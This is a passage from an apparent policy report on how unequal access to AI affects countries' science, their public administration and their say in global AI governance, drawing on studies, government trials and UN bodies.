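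The estimated effect on output was small. Among American programmers, an increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more contributions per quarter. If the effect is proportional to use and the same in every country, China's 12% use would raise contributions by 1.5%, and the difference in use would put American programmers about 2% ahead. Daniotti et al. think that errors in detecting AI code make their 3.6% estimate too low, and they cite experiments that imply gains of up to 15.7% at the American level of use. At 15.7%, the American lead over China would be about 9%.

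Who gains from AI may matter more than how much of it a country uses. Programmers new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced, but only the experienced programmers produced more. Their output rose by 6.2% at the average level of use. Daniotti et al. suggest that this is because experienced programmers spot a model's mistakes faster. If the same is true in science, AI will help most where there are already many senior researchers, and a young university that gives every doctoral student a subscription may benefit little. But the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban that covered the longest period found the opposite, with the newest programmers losing the most output.

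None of the six countries is low-income or in Africa or Latin America. The Chinese figure may be inaccurate, because many programmers there use another website, Gitee. It also fits poorly with Chinese scientists' heavy use of ChatGPT in preprints. A country can be ahead in one use of AI and behind in another, so no single figure shows how much its scientists use AI.

### What a direct test would need

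None of these studies isolates the effect of access to frontier models on a country's science. Kusumegi and colleagues compared users with non-users, and Daniotti and colleagues measured use among people who mostly had access already. Bao and colleagues studied countries without legal access, but they measured whether scientists used ChatGPT, not its effect on those countries' scientific output. The research on compute covers access to chips rather than models. Italy's ban came closer to a good test, but it was short, and the studies of it followed programmers and financial analysts.

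A research funder could run a better test by giving a randomly chosen half of the laboratories in several poorer countries a year's use of a frontier model, and the other half a good open-weight model. Reviewers who don't know which laboratories had which model would then judge the results. If 100 of 200 laboratories each received $10,000 of credit for the frontier model, their access would cost $1 million. The trial would measure the benefit to a laboratory but not effects on the whole country, such as scientists staying instead of emigrating because they have better tools at home.

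### Models that only a few scientists can use

Some research relies on AI models that researchers cannot buy access to at any price. On 5 October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions, one about how fast computers can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other about how fast they can find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

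On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of 1980s predictions in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

Countries without such ties still get the results. A student in Dhaka can read both proofs and build on them. In the first case, at least, no one loses a practical advantage either. The new method's running time grows with the list's length to the power of 1.9992 instead of 2, which for a billion numbers would save less than 2% of the time even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters because computer scientists had used the old assumptions to argue that many other problems could not be solved faster.

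Researchers without early access to frontier models lose the chance to make discoveries first. A mathematician who gets a model six months late may find that someone else has already published the theorem, whereas a tax office with the same delay can still do all its audits. Scientific credit goes mostly to whoever is first, and credit leads to jobs and grants. The people with early access also choose which problems to work on. An AI company has good reason to try a famous conjecture, because it shows off the company's model, and less reason to investigate why a malaria drug has stopped working in southern Malawi.

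Invitations are likely to go to researchers who already have contacts. In Brito Cruz's figures for 2021–2024, 3.6% of articles from high-income countries had authors from both universities and companies, compared with 1.9% of those from low- and middle-income countries.

Governments have begun to negotiate access for their scientists. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced early access to its scientific AI tools for all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, starting with AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and refines hypotheses. The same month it promised British scientists priority access to several such tools. These agreements cover particular products, so they don't necessarily include the company's strongest internal model. Such deals also favour countries with something to offer in return, such as large laboratories, valuable data or a big market. Smaller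 countries could negotiate together and ask for a set number of places for their scientists on projects that use internal models.

### AlphaFold, a free release

AlphaFold shows that a company can make a leading scientific AI system available almost everywhere. Google DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Working out a shape used to take months or years of laboratory work. The company put its predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used it, including over 1 million users in low- and middle-income countries, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

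Even so, richer countries use the database more. Low- and middle-income countries have 56% of the world's scientific authors by Brito Cruz's count, but about a third of the database's users. If both sources group countries in the same way, a scientist in a high-income country is more than twice as likely to have used it. User counts also don't show how many discoveries the database led to, or where.

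It would be hard to release a frontier language model the way DeepMind released its protein shapes. DeepMind computed each shape once, and looking it up costs almost nothing, so a laboratory needs only a browser. A language model costs money every time someone uses it. Publishing protein shapes also carries little risk for a company, whereas a general model that can analyse a parasite's genes may also be able to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

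DeepMind was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3. When it introduced the model in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions, and DeepMind did not release the code until November. The malaria laboratory can still use the original database to look up the shape of a parasite protein in minutes and see where a drug might bind. It can then test the drug on parasites from local patients, which laboratories abroad are unlikely to do for it.

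## Effects on public administration and policy analysis

Ministries rarely publish their drafts or say who wrote them, so researchers can't search government analysis for signs of AI as they have searched papers and code. Most of the evidence comes from trials in which officials got an AI assistant and then reported how much time it saved them.

### Costing a fuel subsidy reform

Suppose a country sells petrol at $0.60 a litre, although each litre costs $1.00 to import and distribute. People buy 500 million litres a year, so the subsidy costs $200 million. The finance minister wants to know who would lose if the government ended it, and what it would cost to compensate poor households.

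The analyst starts with fuel sales, import costs and a household survey that shows who buys petrol. If these records are on paper, AI can help digitise them. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which AI digitised large tables at a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing, while the share of tables with structural errors fell from 61% to 0.35%. If nobody carried out the survey, however, AI cannot make up for the missing data. Getting permission to use the data may also take longer than scanning them, because customs, the fuel regulator and the statistics agency may each hold part of the data, and agencies often lack a clear mandate or a reason to share.

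A model is probably most useful in the next step, reviewing what happened when other countries cut their subsidies. It can read fifty reports in an afternoon, and the analyst can check its summary against the originals.

A frontier model can write a program that multiplies each household's petrol use by a 40-cent price rise and sorts households by income. Using sales figures, the model would estimate that people in the country would lose $200 million a year if they kept buying as much petrol. But if smugglers take a fifth of that petrol across the border, where it sells for more, people at home would lose only $160 million. A customs officer would know about the smuggling, but a colleague who checked only the program's arithmetic would miss the error.

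Compensation is harder still, because the government has to find the poor households. In Bangladesh, researchers tested whether a machine learning model could do this from phone records. They surveyed 5,000 households to see who was poor and trained the model on more than 1,500 features of phone use. According to the World Bank, the model found 32% of the poor households, compared with 52% for a traditional survey of what people own and 21% for a random draw. If the finance ministry used the model to distribute $50 million in compensation, $34 million would go to households that didn't qualify. A more capable chatbot wouldn't help, because phone use in Bangladesh was only weakly related to poverty.

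The model can then draft the cabinet paper in minutes, including the $200 million if nobody has corrected it.

### Time saved in Britain

In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which ran from September to December 2024, 20,000 British officials used a paid version of Copilot that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) points out that the experiment had no formal comparison group and relied on what users reported, although the World Bank calls it a randomised controlled trial.

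The department's own trial did include a comparison group, surveying 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without. After adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of a working day. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. However, the department gave out licences first come, first served, so enthusiasts were more likely to get one, and nobody measured the time or the quality independently. Frontline staff in job centres took no part.

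The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used week-long diaries kept by 300 licence holders. After deducting time spent on output that they didn't use and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot, the department found that Copilot saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document and 0.2 hours on writing an email, but added 0.6 hours to scheduling. It found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without a licence hadn't noticed any improvement. Policy and legal staff, whose work depends on context and exact wording, found Copilot less useful than human resources and communications staff did.

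### Did the work get better?

The Department for Business and Trade also watched 11 people do short tasks with or without Copilot, and an analyst who did not know who had used it marked the results. The sample was tiny, but a larger and better trial found a similar pattern. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland a tool based on GPT-4o. The staff answered questions about either an insurance company's report or a large insurance dataset.

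| Task | Score with AI | Score without AI | Minutes with AI | Minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports, Britain | 4 out of 5 | 2.5 out of 5 | 13 | 42 |
| Analysing data in Excel, Britain | 1.5 out of 5 | 2.7 out of 5 | 25 | 21 |
| Questions on a document, Ireland | 2.21 | 1.89 | 33 | 50 |
| Questions on a dataset, Ireland | 32.3 out of 40 | 36.5 out of 40 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

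AI helped with text tasks but worsened results on numerical ones, and costing a subsidy involves both. Even with text, the Irish staff who used AI did well when the answer was in one part of the report but poorly when they had to combine information from several parts.

These trials used models from 2024 or earlier. Today's agents are much better at turning a folder of files into a spreadsheet, so the results for data analysis are probably out of date. The warning about self-reported time still holds, because the British diary keepers believed Copilot saved them time on data analysis, while observed participants took longer and made more mistakes.

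### Trials in poorer countries

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on what they call the first large-scale field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani rulings and statutes, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

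Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. Court records count cases by district, so the researchers compared districts by how many of their judges had the specific training. A district with the median share of these judges resolved about 1,850 more cases a year than a district with none, or 6.3% of an average district's annual total. Appeals fell slightly, so resolving more cases doesn't seem to have made decisions worse. The specific training shifted judges' use of the assistant towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions whose answers take longer to check.

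This is better evidence than any of the British trials provide, because the outcome comes from court records instead of users' impressions. The assistant needed an existing digital collection of rulings, and it avoided the problems that models have with less common languages because the courts work partly in English.

Few other studies test AI inside poorer countries' administrations, and most are smaller or weaker:

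- In Zambia, the statistics agency gives every job in its labour survey one code for the industry and one for the occupation. IGC's *Artificial intelligence in national statistics* compared GPT-4 Turbo with the agency's interviewers on 1,059 answers that head office had already coded. The model was 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate on industries and 21 points less accurate on full occupation codes. It worked without the codebooks, so a newer model that had them would probably do better.
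- In India, election officials could put questions about the rules to an assistant. IDinsight's *ElectionGPT* estimates that it saved 1,000 to 3,500 hours over 16,000 queries, or 4 to 13 minutes each. IDinsight helped to develop the system, and the figure is its own estimate.
- Researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned senior officials to workshops about AI. *AI Education as State Capacity* reports that the workshops increased the money these officials put into digitisation. The experiment tested a course, so it can't show what an assistant does for a ministry's analysis.

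Evaluation is rare in richer governments too. The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* (2026) reviewed official guidelines from 14 countries and found that few governments systematically measure how well their AI tools perform or what effect they have.

### The same advice for strong and weak performers

AI advice can help some users and harm others. In a five-month experiment in Kenya, researchers randomly assigned 640 small-business owners either an AI mentor, based on GPT-4, that they could consult over WhatsApp or a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing well beforehand did about 15% better with it, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The more successful owners may have been better at recognising which suggestions suited their business.

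In Ireland, weaker staff gained the most from AI. Staff who scored in the bottom half on an earlier test averaged 1.38 without AI and 2.12 with it. Those in the top half averaged 2.05 without it and 2.28 with it.

The results probably differ because the tasks were different. Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave their staff set questions about a document that contained the answers. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, choose among the suggestions and then risk their own money. Policy analysis includes both kinds of task. A junior analyst who has to find last year's diesel imports in a 200-page report will probably benefit from a model. One who asks it whether to end the subsidy at once or over three years is in a position more like that of the Kenyan owners.

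A government office is more likely than a shopkeeper to catch a bad suggestion from an AI model, because several people usually read a draft before anyone acts on it. But a ministry with two economists may have no second reader when one is on leave, and a wrong decision about fuel prices affects far more people than a wrong decision in one shop.

### How many officials use AI

The headline figure in the Center for Data Innovation's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) comes from a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 officials in ten countries, according to iAfrica (2026). None of the ten is a low-income country, and wealth doesn't predict use very well among them. The survey classes India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia as advanced, and Germany, France and Japan as cautious.

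The World Bank surveyed governments rather than individual officials. Of the 129 economies it contacted, 57 answered the main questions. None of the 12 low-income governments among them had an enterprise licence for generative AI, and only 4 of the 12 lower-middle-income governments did. In the poorer half of the sample, 17% of governments had formal guidelines, compared with 54% in the richer half. Governments with an active digital agency were probably more likely to reply, so the true figures for poorer countries may be lower.

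Officials may use AI tools before their office has licensed any. In a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, which the World Bank cites, 44% had used AI at work and only 9% had received guidance on it. An analyst with no approved tool can paste the household survey into a free chatbot, and the ministry won't know that citizens' data have left its systems. This private use may help the analyst, but the office learns nothing from it about which tasks the model gets wrong.

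### What a readiness index measures

Advanced economies average 0.68 out of 1 on the IMF's preparedness index, which several growth forecasts rely on, compared with 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries, according to Brookings. Because the index covers infrastructure and regulation, among other things, a country can raise its score by laying cables or passing a data protection law.

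The index doesn't record whether the finance ministry has a recent household survey, whether an analyst may use it, or whether the minister reads the result. It also gives each country one score, although offices in the same government differ a great deal. A tax authority may have years of digital returns while the land registry works on paper. The World Bank therefore recommends judging readiness agency by agency. It advises offices with partly paper-based systems to start by using existing tools for low-risk work, and to leave building complex models to the few agencies with excellent data and staff.

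A government can score highly on such an index and still fail to catch its own mistakes. The Netherlands has the networks, skills and laws that raise a country's score, but between 2015 and 2019 an automated system at its tax administration wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, disproportionately people from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

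### What models know about poorer countries

A model can only help with a country's policy if it has some information about the country. The World Bank tested four leading models with questions about 20 public services in 166 countries, such as renewing an identity card or registering a business. The models did better on countries that score well on the United Nations' index of online government. Their answers also scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher for countries with English as their main official language than for others, even after the researchers accounted for income and other measures of government readiness.

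Poorer countries tend to have less developed online services, so their officials and citizens will often get worse answers from the same model. A government can reduce this disadvantage by publishing its rules online in machine-readable form. An analyst can also give the model relevant documents, such as the fuel price formula and the budget law. But an analyst who doesn't know that the formula changed last year won't think to supply the new one.

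The test covered facts about services, and there is much less evidence on whether models also frame policy questions the way richer countries do. The United Nations panel warns that models trained on the same large collections of text may reflect dominant languages and perspectives at the expense of others. In the fuel example, a model might recommend paying compensation into bank accounts because many of the reforms described in its training data did so, even though most poor households in the country don't have accounts. This error is plausible but may not be common. A ministry could check how often it occurs by giving a model several old reform proposals and asking local economists to mark the assumptions in its responses that don't fit the country.

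### Relying on a foreign service

Most countries' governments use models that they can't build, inspect or audit, according to the United Nations panel. A ministry's dependence often grows gradually. The World Bank describes vendors that offer free pilots, exclusive contracts and bundled features. As an office stores more documents in the product and builds its routines around it, switching gets more expensive, and the vendor can raise its price.

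The service can also stop altogether, as Fable 5 did for every customer in June 2026. How much an office loses depends on what it asked the model to do. If the model wrote a program to calculate the subsidy's cost, the ministry can still run it with next year's prices, but if the analyst asked the model for the answer each time, the ministry has only the old answers. The loss is worse if the office has stopped teaching new staff how to do the calculation, because training an analyst takes longer than replacing the model, which may take only hours.

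Keeping all government data and systems inside the country also carries risks. In 2022 Ukraine's parliament lifted a ban on storing government data in the cloud, and more than 100 state registers moved to international providers. The registers kept working while the war destroyed buildings and equipment in Ukraine. A small state that can't monitor its own servers for intruders may also be safer with a foreign company, as long as it keeps a copy of its data and the right to end the contract. The World Bank recommends smaller contracts that a government can move to another vendor, and a permanent budget for the staff who maintain the system.

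### A ministry with two economists

The most hopeful view is that small, poor states could gain more from AI than rich ones. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) argues that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

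The best argument for this view is that a small ministry could do work that it now doesn't do at all. If nobody has time to cost the fuel reform, the minister decides without an estimate, and even a rough one that the analyst has checked for obvious mistakes is an improvement. Saving time is a weak argument because small teams would save little in total. At 19 minutes a day each, two economists would save 38 minutes, while 20 would save most of one person's working day.

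Several results support this. Pakistan's courts, which have very few judges, resolved more cases. In Kenya, clinicians who had an AI system to check their decisions made 14% fewer recommendations that posed critical risks, according to the Center for Global Development. Google gives 80 countries, many of them poor, free flood forecasts comparable to those available in Europe. Few of these countries' weather services could have produced such forecasts alone.

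*How will the state think with the assistance of ChatGPT* imagines an official in Niger preparing a note for the minister with an AI assistant that draws on experience from Africa, South America and Asia. Other agencies do the same, and the assistant translates the notes for a meeting with neighbouring countries. A real ministry may lack any of the conditions in this story: the official already knows the field well enough to question the assistant, the official has time to think about the answers, all the agencies have the tool, and the minister wants their advice.

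The hopeful view is therefore most convincing for work that an official can check quickly, such as summaries, translations and calculations with a known method. It is less convincing for choosing a reform, where mistakes are harder to see and a small office has fewer people to notice them. Neighbouring ministries with similar subsidies could lend each other an economist for a week to check the assumptions.

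## What unequal capacity means for the legitimacy of global AI governance

A ministry with two economists may also have to send one of them abroad to negotiate rules for AI. Suppose an official from Malawi attends talks on a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to affected countries. A company claims its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with fraud. The official has the same right to speak and vote as the American delegate, but has no colleague who can check whether the company tested the safeguards in Chichewa.

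### Three sources of legitimacy

An international body is legitimate when countries accept its right to make rules and follow them for reasons other than fear of punishment. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who wrote about the European Union, identified two sources of this acceptance. One is participation ("input"), where those affected by a decision have a say in it. The other is results ("output"), where the decisions solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process ("throughput"), which depends on how open it is, how fairly it treats each side and whether those who run it are accountable.

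Unequal capacity damages all three. To participate, a government needs staff and a position for them to defend, but fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the United Nations panel. Travel is another obstacle. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that AI governance discussions are concentrated in Geneva.

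The process is less fair if only some delegations can check others' claims. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages than in English, so the company's 99% figure could well be lower in Chichewa. Malawi's official can ask about this but cannot check the answer.

The results may then suit the countries that could document their problems. The panel's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may miss. If the new rule covers bank fraud but not mobile money, it will do little for Malawi, even if the country's official attended every meeting.

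Like most countries, many rich ones can't assess frontier models, and the panel adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. But a rich country is more likely to have a close ally that can test models and will share the results.

Many countries regulate medicines that they couldn't manufacture. Their regulators can read the results of clinical trials or rely on a foreign regulator they trust. At a discussion described by the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, some experts argued that countries can't effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build, which seems too strong given this example. To govern AI, a government likewise needs to be able to check a model, or have access to someone who can check it for the government.

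### Where the figure of 118 countries comes from

The UN panel's 2026 report states that 118 countries are not engaged in major AI governance discussions, and credits the figure to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. The count is older and narrower than that suggests. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body, a group of experts formed in 2023, checked which UN members had joined any of seven initiatives:

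- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

| UN regional group | Members | Members in none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
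| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The result depends heavily on what the advisory body chose to count. It left out regional initiatives and everything the UN itself had done, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. It also didn't count a country as taking part just because the African Union or the European Union did. Only G7 members could get a full score, because one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement. Endorsing a finished text generally counted as much as helping to write it, so the figure is a poor measure of influence.

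Some of the countries missing from the initiatives did have AI capacity. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted in a later presentation that nine of them were among the world's top 60 AI nations. Several of the initiatives came from groups that choose their own members, so a country could be absent because nobody had invited it.

The figure also no longer describes who takes part. Bhutan, Ethiopia and Bangladesh, which were in none of the seven initiatives, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's talks in Geneva that July. The UN has 193 members, so about 30 were absent. Even if all 30 were among the 118 countries, about 88 of the 118 attended. Attendance has improved quickly, but attending does not give a delegation more technical staff.

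### The UN's scientific panel

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel's task is to summarise existing AI research in an annual report for all governments. It documents evidence and disagreements but doesn't prescribe policies, and military AI is outside its mandate.

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates. Eight are from African countries, and the United States, China and Germany have two each. The United States and China together have 10% of the seats and 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters.

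The General Assembly created the panel without a vote, but the United States requested one in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to a state-owned bank.

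The panel gives a small delegation a low-cost substitute for some of the expertise it lacks. Malawi's official can cite the panel's finding on low-resource languages and ask the company to respond to it. But the panel relies on existing research, so it can't help much when only the developer has the data.

Acceptance of the UN scientific panel on AI's findings also depends on trust in how the panel works. Before it had written anything, Britain's representative urged it to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a foundation, the Omidyar Network. Rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies meant to serve the Global South, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). There is no sign that the donors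 influenced the panel's findings, but a wider group of donors would make its independence easier to defend.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting where all UN members can discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at a lower level, sending a White House adviser who spoke about economic growth and the use of AI.

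*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims overlap, since a country that can't assess a model can't tell whether it is safe. But many governments also had a financial reason to choose capacity-building, because they would receive the help.

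The Dialogue produced no treaty, but its co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise if countries build capacity; gaps in computing power and skills need sustained investment; AI must respect human rights and especially protect children; and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these points, and none specifies what a government or company should do.

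According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), Costa Rica proposed that countries agree by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in many languages. This would help a small delegation more than another declaration of principles. If incident reports had the same format everywhere, for example, Malawi could learn from a mobile money scam in Kenya without investigating it from scratch.

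The Dialogue's next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. It is the only further meeting the Dialogue currently has a mandate for, while the panel's members serve until 2029. Chatham House warns that a new Secretary-General could give the Dialogue a lower priority.

### What other forums offer

The G7 gives countries without frontier models the least formal say. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, France, the leaders of seven rich countries had a working lunch with technology executives, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. An invitation gives Kenya a chance to speak directly to the leaders and companies that matter most, but the next host doesn't have to invite it again. The leaders also made commitments on children's safety,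 which could benefit children in other countries if companies apply the same protections worldwide.

The New Delhi summit in February was much more inclusive. Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations supported its declaration at first, and three more countries joined within days. Both the United States and China endorsed it. The declaration calls for wider access to AI resources and lists voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contains no concrete commitments. A country without a frontier model could cite the declaration when asking for help but could not use it to demand any.

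China has gone further by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed by the end of the month, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, it offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

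President Xi Jinping has since promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. If the 118 countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year. Eight places would make a difference to a ministry with two economists, though China would presumably decide what the courses teach.

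Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some speakers dismissed WAICO as mostly optics, with no Western and few African participants. But ten of the 29 founders are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The speakers' point about commitments is stronger, because China has so far done more to help other countries build capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

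Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June. Many of them want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models after the June cut-off, so they appear to value the group more as protection than as a place to write rules. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which shows that a country doesn't yet have to choose between them.

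### Can a forum for everyone bind the leaders?

Supporters of universal talks argue that countries won't accept rules made by a few others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The advisory body also argued that because AI crosses borders, rules covering only some countries let others attract business with weaker ones, and make incidents that involve several countries harder to detect and handle. Wide participation is more pressing with open-weight models, because even if the United States and China agreed to limit their use, they would need other governments to enforce those limits on servers in dozens of countries. A government that had no say in the rules would have less reason to assign its few specialists to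 enforcing them.

Sceptics reply that a global agreement would be worth little without the United States and China, the two countries that build the models. Chatham House argues that neither has an incentive to accept binding limits at present. The United States can already regulate the many large AI companies based there, so a treaty would only restrict its choices. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training. The UN usually works by consensus, so it tends to settle for what the least willing member will accept. Developing countries don't necessarily push for strict rules either, because many depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about getting it.

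This explains well why a binding treaty is unlikely soon, but the incentives could change. In June 2026 the US government showed that it would restrict a leading model when it saw a security threat, although it acted alone. Chatham House itself thinks that lasting international governance may emerge only after a crisis. If so, governments would save time by agreeing beforehand on what counts as an incident and whom to tell.

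Countries can also influence companies as customers, without a treaty. If a hundred governments asked for the same evidence before buying a model, a company could prepare it once and sell to all of them. About two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South, but its share of spending is much smaller, and a company can stay out of a country whose demands cost too much to meet. The European Union is a far richer market, yet Chatham House finds that few countries have followed its lead on AI law.

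Countries sometimes accept rules they didn't write. China isn't a member of the OECD, but in 2019 it endorsed the G20's AI principles, which drew on the OECD's. Accepting them was easy, though, because they were voluntary and undemanding.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the UN Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. How much this matters depends on the rule. A common format for incident reports becomes more useful with every country that adopts it, and it can start without the United States or China. A limit on training the most powerful models would achieve little without both of them, even if all the other UN members signed it.

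### Does inclusion improve compliance?

Few international rules on AI are binding, so there is little compliance to study, but evidence from other fields partly supports the case for inclusion. In a 2010 experiment, the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a game in which each could gain by exploiting the others. A rule that made this less profitable increased cooperation more when the students had voted for it than when a computer had imposed it. The result suggests that taking part in a decision can itself change behaviour, but students in a laboratory differ greatly from governments competing for military and economic power.

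Compliance is hard to interpret even when the agreement is a treaty. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most of their agreements because those agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. By that reasoning, full compliance with the New Delhi declaration would be almost no evidence of its legitimacy.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has phased out nearly all production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required costly changes. China and India stayed out at first. They joined in the early 1990s, after the members had agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol. Inclusion alone doesn't explain its success, because the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and industry had found substitutes for many of the chemicals.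 But the case suggests that including countries in decisions does more to win their support when they also get the means to carry out those decisions.

### A global fund for AI

The UN advisory body proposed a fund of this kind for AI in 2024. It would pay for computing power, shared data and models, testing tools and research. That September, UN members asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposal into account. The scientific panel says such a fund may help. Fudan University lists how to finance and run it among the open questions. In July 2026 Guterres promised to present proposals on capacity soon, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

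Voluntary funding is a weak basis for expertise that countries need every year. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute. If each of the 118 countries did the same, the total would be £11.8 billion. The scientific panel suggests regional institutes as one way to build capacity, and five with the same budget as Britain's would cost £500 million over two years.

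A fund could start much smaller, with negotiators from several neighbouring countries sharing one specialist who reads the companies' evidence before each meeting and tells them what to ask. In the talks on incident reporting, Malawi's official would then know to request the test results in Chichewa and would have someone to check them.

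## What unequal capacity means for cooperation on AI safety

Cooperation on AI safety often requires governments to give something up to prevent harm that may never happen, whereas incident reports deal with past harm. For example, governments might agree to restrict a kind of model that could help people attack power grids. A government that can't test the model has to decide how far to trust a government or company that can.

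### What a rival's warning is worth

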